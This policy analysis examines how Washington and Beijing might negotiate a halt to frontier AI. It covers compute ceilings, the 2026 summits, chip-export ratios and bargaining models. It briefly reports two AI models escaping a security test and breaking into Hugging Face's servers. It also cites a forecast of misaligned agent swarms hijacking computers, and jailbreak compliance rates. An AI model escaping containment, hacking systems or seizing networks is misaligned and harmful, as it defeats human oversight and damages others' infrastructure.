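Perplexity measures a single copy of a model. The model processes the text once, with no time to reason and no second attempt, so the result does not depend on how many chips its owner has. OpenAI's aim of limiting superintelligence "relative to people" does not specify whether to assess one copy or all the copies a country runs. The choice matters because a model no better than one good engineer can do much more when a country runs a million copies of it. Chinese negotiators would have good reason to raise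 this.

A limit on whole deployments would be very hard to enforce. Inspectors would have to know how many copies were working on the same problem, which means watching ordinary use inside data centres. The limit would also indirectly restrict chips, and Washington would lose the part of its lead that a common ceiling otherwise leaves intact.

Negotiators could instead test each model with a fixed compute budget, such as the amount a well-funded user might use on one task. This would measure the gains from long reasoning, which perplexity misses, but not the benefit of the extra copies that only the country with more compute can run. If the budget were small, a model could stay under the ceiling in testing and then do far more for a government that used a hundred times as much compute on a single problem. A larger budget would reduce this problem, but models would reach the ceiling at a lower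 level of quality, and American developers, whose models are better, would reach it first.

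## What Washington and Beijing say, and terms that could offset the gaps

Neither Washington nor Beijing has endorsed a halt, whether through compute thresholds or limits on capability. In 2026 both said that people must stay in control of AI and set up ways to discuss it, but neither has publicly offered to limit its own training runs or models. Arguments about what each would want in return for such limits come mostly from company executives, academics and think tanks.

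### What the two leaders have agreed

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) treats that modest agreement as a starting point for wider cooperation. Donald Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

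The September summit produced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments had confirmed the channel, but it reported no major breakthroughs.

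The channel could help in a case like the one in July, when two OpenAI models escaped from a security test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It was probably easy to agree on because it would not require either country to slow down or give up any lead.

Accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November differ. Trump said the next day that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails" (quoted in *Trump on superintelligence*, a 2026 LessWrong post by jacquesthibs on Chinese views of AI risk). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

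The Chinese record, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls on the two countries to coordinate against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It does not mention guardrails or military decisions, so for now the American account is the only source for those two agreements.

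Trump's position also limits how far "joint guardrails" can go. At the same talks, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

### Washington wants to stay ahead

American officials have rejected a halt more clearly than Chinese officials have. On 15 September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium on AI development would make the United States lose its edge over China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Bessent said AI developers should answer for what they create, but that staying ahead of China was important.

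After the Shenzhen meeting he went further, saying that American developers had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. He saw no conflict between that and the agreement on military decisions. The Commerce Department had announced its new limits on remote access to chips days before the two leaders met.

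The White House has announced only talks about risks and benefits, but people outside the government have asked for more. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on Washington to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. IFP recommends using the dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capability and to prepare ways to verify compliance, which would give the two governments a basis for a halt.

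### Beijing wants control without a slowdown

Xi said at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July that human wisdom and international consensus should always guide AI development (Chen and Gu, 2026, *China advances AI governance on all fronts*). The foreign ministry was cooler when American executives began calling for a slower pace in September. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said on 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper good global governance.

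The day before, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had published an essay on the dangers of AI. Thorbecke (2026), in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, reports that Chen's main worry was deepfakes and influence operations that could upset social stability, followed by cyber threats. He did not mention human extinction. Chen and Bessent therefore share at least one concern, cyberattacks.

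The Communist Party's journals reflect government policy only indirectly. In July the website of its theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a commentary signed Zhong Yan about the Hugging Face break-in. Zhong accepted that AI escaping human control was a real risk, faulted the American approach for too little attention to safety, and asked leading companies to develop AI prudently. But Zhong wrote that refusing to develop or use AI was never the answer.

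On 16 November *Qiushi* published an article on the danger of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Some readers may take the article as the journal's own view. It does not call for slowing down, but it weakens the idea that Beijing is content to follow a few months behind because it does not take recursive self-improvement seriously.

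Ten days later, the Party's main newspaper, People's Daily, praised AI as an engine of growth in *The intelligent economy* (2026). Chinese companies are not slowing down either. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

Commentators gave the harshest reading of the American debate. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, a report for the nationalist state tabloid Global Times, Qi Xijia (2026) quoted Chinese experts who thought executives asking for a slowdown and officials refusing one both wanted to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said American companies wanted others to slow down while they kept running. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose investments had not yet given them an overwhelming lead.

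Ma also predicted that no company would really slow down. That was too strong, because OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models that month and Anthropic later put off its next pre-training run. The suspicion of containment is better supported. While calling for pacing, Amodei also asked for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, and he promised that pacing would not sacrifice the American lead. This does not prove that his fears are insincere, but a Chinese official who read only the terms would find little in them for China. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) writes that Beijing sees the calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back.

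### Negotiating from a lead

Coordination with China is the last of three steps in Amodei's September plan. The first is to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic has already committed to do. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. In the third, the governments of those countries would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". Amodei says the steps need not happen strictly in that order. On 13 September he told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China did not slow down too.

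Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published on 14 May, the day Trump and Xi met in Beijing, explains why the company wants a lead first. Anthropic argues that a close race makes safety harder because companies on both sides rush their releases and governments hesitate to regulate. It thinks the United States might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if Washington closed the loopholes in its chip controls and stopped distillation. That lead would give American developers time for precautions and give Washington leverage over Beijing. Anthropic writes that prospects for productive talks on safety "are best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage".

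A lead near the bottom of that range looks possible. By the lag formula, Chinese developers would be eight to 14 months behind if they lost both foreign chips and distillation. If instead they could copy nothing and American developers kept working 1.9 times as fast as they did, a lag of four to eight months at the end of 2026 would grow to about 15 to 19 months by the end of 2028. Both results depend on much better enforcement than Washington has managed, and Rhodium Group expects a muddled outcome.

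Timing is a bigger problem. In September Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a swarm of badly aligned AI agents could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. That would be between March and September 2027, before the United States could build a lead of a year or more. If he is right, Washington would have to open talks with roughly the lead it has now.

A big lead also may not make talks easier. Roussel and colleagues found in their game that a close race increases the pressure to hurry, but that a state far behind may also race because it sees a small chance of overtaking. The 1972 missile freeze came when the superpowers were roughly equal. A lead gives Washington leverage only if Washington is willing to trade some of it away. Anthropic wants to lock in the lead, and Beijing gains little from talks meant to preserve the gap.

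Anthropic also points out that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In US government tests using a common jailbreaking method, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These are good reasons to want talks, but they do not show that a larger American lead would improve Chinese safety practices, which might improve faster if American developers shared their safety methods.

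### Threatening trade

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, published on 6 October, Goldstein and Salib think China will refuse any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. Their argument holds only if China cares a great deal about being in second place, would be hurt by the loss of trade, and believes Washington would carry out the threat.

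Chinese writing supports the claim that Beijing would not accept permanent second place. In a June 2026 article in Red Flag Manuscript, a sister journal of *Qiushi*, Yang Jianlei listed China's weaknesses in AI. His deeper worry was that China had grown used to "following" innovation, and he called moving from following to leading the key problem to solve now. Xi wants relations with Washington to rest on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", which is hard to reconcile with a treaty that ranks the two countries. But Beijing might accept second place for three or five years if the deal then expired or if the gap narrowed on a schedule.

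The damage Washington has to threaten depends on what Beijing expects without a deal. Suppose Beijing gives its chip industry a 60% chance of doing well under strict American controls. By Rhodium's ratios for 2030, it can expect 12.2% of the two countries' combined compute without a deal, but only 10% under a stock freeze at nine to one. If Beijing is sure Washington would carry out the threat, the damage has to be worth at least 2.2 percentage points of compute to Beijing. Doubt raises that figure quickly, to 4.4 points if Beijing sees a 50% chance that Washington would follow through and about nine if it sees a 25% chance. Nobody knows how many dollars of exports Beijing would give up for a point of compute.

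Beijing has reason for doubt. In April 2025 Washington raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 145%, and Beijing responded with 125% tariffs and export licensing for rare earths, which manufacturers need for strong magnets. In May the two sides cut their tariffs for 90 days, and they later extended the pause. One contributor to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* warned that the pauses were losing credibility as leverage, and listed Chinese minerals and magnets among the things Washington was trying to secure. By December 2025, The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* argued that fear of trade disruption was reshaping American strategy.

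US–China relations in late 2026 make a threat to throttle trade even less believable. The two governments are working on tariff cuts covering about $30 billion of imports from each other, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. Bessent said after Shenzhen that the United States did not want to decouple from China economically. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The threat would put all of this at risk for a deal that Washington has not said it wants.

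Chips are the one area where throttling clearly hurts China a lot. With the same 60% odds, China would have 21.7% of the two countries' compute in 2030 under Rhodium's forecasts if Washington keeps bargaining over its controls, and 12.2% if it enforces them strictly. That gap of more than nine points is four times what is needed for the threat to work. But Washington began tightening in November without asking for a halt in return, so it has already used part of that threat. It could now offer to relax the controls as part of a deal.

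### How large an offer would have to be

The price of a halt depends on how much each government fears a race. Take the simplified game used earlier, in which racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a safe win is worth 1, a loss 0 and a catastrophe −C. Suppose both states race if there is no deal, and China would win 30% of the races that end safely. Suppose also that a halt removes the risk and leaves China a share s of the gains from AI. China does better by signing if

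s > 0.85 × 0.3 − 0.15C

and the United States does better by signing if

1 − s > 0.85 × 0.7 − 0.15C

where C can differ between the two governments. The table gives the smallest share that would satisfy China and the largest that the United States would give up.

| How bad a government thinks a catastrophe is (C) | Least China would accept | Most the United States would give |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no worse than losing) | 25.5% | 40.5% |
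| 1 | 10.5% | 55.5% |
| 2 | nothing | 70.5% |

A freeze at a nine-to-one US compute advantage would leave China with 10% of the two countries' compute. If that is a fair measure of China's share of the gains, a Chinese government that puts C at 1 would be almost satisfied without compensation. A government that thinks a catastrophe is no worse than losing would need another 15 percentage points.

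The *Qiushi* article therefore matters for bargaining, even though it did not call for a halt. If Beijing comes to share the fears it describes, Washington would have to concede less to get a deal. A frightened government also has a reason to hide its fear to get better terms, so Chinese dismissals of warnings as "fearmongering" are weak evidence of what the country's leaders believe. When American officials talk only about winning, that is similarly weak evidence of what they believe.

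The model assumes that the agreement removes all the risk and that nobody cheats, which favors a halt. It also assumes that the two states can divide the gains, but the available offers are chips, machines, models and research.

### Beijing and the H200

Washington has already offered chips without asking for restraint in return. Trump's decision in December 2025 to license Nvidia's H200 alarmed American critics. Rush Doshi, a former National Security Council official quoted by the Carnegie Endowment, warned that exporting American hardware was "possibly decisive in the AI race".

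Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, but Beijing held up about 600,000 of them in Hong Kong. On the earlier rough totals of 20 million H100-equivalents for the United States and 3.3 million for China, those 600,000 chips alone would have cut the US–China compute ratio from about 6:1 to 5.1:1. Two million would have cut it to 3.8:1 and raised China's share of the two countries' compute from 14% to 21%, a larger gain than any freeze under discussion offers China.

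Beijing was reluctant despite Chinese companies' demand for chips. Tencent's Wang Qi, then a vice-president of its cloud unit, said in May 2025 that the most severe problem was limited graphics cards and computing resources, according to CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng had said in 2024 that the problem was chip bans and had never been money. Anthropic's paper quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who said access to restricted American chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect.

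The government and the companies seem to want different things. Bessent attributed the "paucity of orders" to Chinese efforts to build their own chips, though he thought the Chinese were probably many years behind. He had a reason to play down the licences, since he was speaking amid spying allegations involving Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. But his account fits Yang's article. Yang identifies foreign control over high-end training chips as China's main technical bottleneck and argues that outside pressure can push a country to innovate. Each H200 that a Chinese company buys is also one less order for Huawei.

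Another possible explanation is that the H200, an older chip that needed Beijing's approval, was less attractive because Chinese companies could rent newer Nvidia chips abroad until November, and others smuggled them in. The new rule on remote access will test this. If Beijing approves large H200 purchases once the rentals end in 2027, it was holding back because better chips were available. If it still holds back, it is willing to give up several points of compute share for independence, and Washington should expect offers of American chips to win fewer concessions than their effect on compute share would suggest.

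### Chips, with and without a ratio

Relaxing chip controls quickly narrows the gap in installed compute. Washington can stop new sales at any time, but it cannot recall delivered chips, which keep working for about four years. During a halt, they would mainly give China more AI workers. They would also shorten the time a secret Chinese programme needs to reach the frozen frontier, which is what makes agreements fail in Gan's model.

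Tying chip sales to a ratio of American to Chinese compute would limit the damage. Phillips-Robins and Tan propose replacing the Biden-era aim of the largest possible lead with a fixed, favourable ratio, and pegging the quality of exported chips to what China can make itself. Suppose the American stock doubles to 40 million H100-equivalents in 2027 and Huawei adds 750,000 to the Chinese stock. The table shows how many H100-equivalents Washington could sell that year while keeping the ratio at or above a chosen level, depending on whether Chinese companies can still rent a million abroad.

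| Ratio to hold | Chinese stock allowed | Sales if rentals continue | Sales if rentals stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 1 | 6.7 million | 2.6 million | 3.6 million |
| 8 to 1 | 5.0 million | 950,000 | 1.95 million |
| 9 to 1 | 4.4 million | 400,000 | 1.4 million |
| 10 to 1 | 4.0 million | none | 950,000 |

To keep the compute gap from widening beyond six to one, the United States would have to sell China more than three times what Huawei makes in a year. Moolenaar's ten-to-one rule would allow no chip sales while rentals continued, but nearly a million chips if the November rule ended the rentals. Washington could therefore replace rentals it cannot supervise with sales it can count, without reducing its lead.

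Under a ratio rule, once China's stock reaches the limit, every extra chip that Huawei makes reduces by one the number China may buy from Nvidia. Until China's own factories can fill the whole allowance, building more of them would make it more independent but give it no extra compute. Beijing would also have a reason to under-report Huawei's output, and this would be hard to detect because outside estimates already differ widely.

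Beijing might care more about chipmaking machines. It seems to want to make its own chips, and advanced lithography tools would help. Rhodium's 2030 forecasts under strict controls put the compute gap at 17:1 if Chinese production is weak and 5:1 if it is strong, and the tools could move China towards the strong case. But China could copy the machines and would keep whatever its engineers learned, so this concession would be the hardest for Washington to undo.

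### Supervised access to compute

The United States could instead let Chinese companies use American chips that stay in someone else's data centre. Chinese companies already get about 30% of their compute this way. Under a treaty, an American company or an international body could operate the data centre, and inspectors could see how many chips each customer used and stop any run above the cap.

Supervised access narrows the same gap as chip sales, but the operator could end it in a day. It would also help with verification. If a Chinese developer did its large runs in a monitored building, inspectors would have fewer chips to find elsewhere, and the two governments could practise inspections on sites that held no Chinese military secrets. For the United States, the main drawbacks would be tying up chips that other customers would pay for and the risk that Chinese companies would use the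 service to train better models if the treaty did not cap training.

Washington would give up little by making this offer because it could cut off the service, but that also makes the offer a poor one for Beijing. The November rule showed how quickly Washington can restrict the use of American chips abroad, and a Chinese planner could reasonably expect it to end any supervised service the same way in a crisis. Washington could make the offer worth more by putting the data centres in a neutral country and requiring a year's notice before either government could withdraw. A longer notice period would give China more security but would also reduce US control.

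### Sharing models and research

If each country froze at its own level, the United States could remove most of China's disadvantage in model quality by giving Chinese users access to its best models, while still running six to 12 times as many copies as China. American companies could provide this access through an online service and cut it off later. But Chinese developers could distil the models in the meantime, and would keep what they had learned.

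Handing over a model's parameters would close the model-quality gap completely and permanently, since nobody could prove that every copy had been deleted. The recipient could also remove the model's safeguards. If Parrack is right that China could steal or copy the American lead anyway, the United States would lose less than it seems, but its government would still have to explain to voters why it had given away a model that China might have failed to steal or copy.

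A promise to share can also make a race less attractive. In the game above, a state that loses gets nothing. Suppose instead that the winner must share its models and the loser receives a fraction L of the value of winning. Two equally matched states that both pause can each expect (1 + L)/2, while a state that races alone can expect 0.85 − 0.15C. Pausing is better when

C > (0.35 − 0.5L) / 0.15

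Raising L from 0 to 0.3 lowers the threshold from 2.3 to 1.3, as in the earlier example, and raising it to 0.6 lowers the threshold to 0.3. Once the loser can expect 70% of what the winner gets, a pause is better even for a state that thinks a catastrophe is no worse than losing.

The winner would have to share after it had won, when nobody could force it to. This is the commitment problem again, and it is especially bad here because winning would also give the winner the means of enforcing everything else. Sharing that starts during the halt is more believable than sharing promised for the end of a race. But if the halt then collapses, the laggard restarts closer to the leader, and Roussel and colleagues found that a race is most likely when the two sides are nearly equal.

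Safety research is the easiest thing to share, because methods for monitoring models or stopping them from escaping a test environment reduce a danger to both countries. These methods narrow neither gap much, so they are weak compensation for the country that a halt would leave in second place. Some also make models more useful, which gives companies a reason to withhold them.

| Offer | Gap it narrows | Cost to the United States | Can Washington take it back? |
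|---|---|---|---|
| Free sale of H200s | Compute | Two million chips cut the ratio from about 6:1 to 3.8:1 | It can stop new sales, but not recall chips |
| Sales tied to a ratio | Neither; stops the compute gap widening | Further growth of its lead | As above |
| Chipmaking machines | Compute, by about 2030 | Possibly most of its lead | No |
| Supervised data centres | Compute | Chips that others would rent | Yes, at once |
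| Online access to top models | Quality | Easier distillation | Access yes, copied skills no |
| Model parameters | Quality | The whole quality lead | No |
| Safety research | Neither, or quality slightly | Little | No |

### Paying in instalments

Washington would prefer concessions it can withdraw, but those would be worth less to Beijing. The usual solution is to split a concession into small parts. If the United States sold 2.6 million H100-equivalents in four equal quarterly deliveries and stopped as soon as inspectors found a breach, it would risk 650,000 at a time, a little less than Huawei's output for 2026. China would risk one quarter's restraint at a time and would keep the chips it had already received.

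Instalments work only while future deliveries are worth more than what a state could gain by cheating now. That holds for chip sales, since China would want the next batch, but less well near the point at which AI can do its own research, because breaking a halt might then be worth more than any number of chips. Instalments also need both governments to keep their policies steady for years. Since 2022 Washington has repeatedly changed its rules on which chips China may have, and Beijing let its companies order the H200 and then held up the deliveries.
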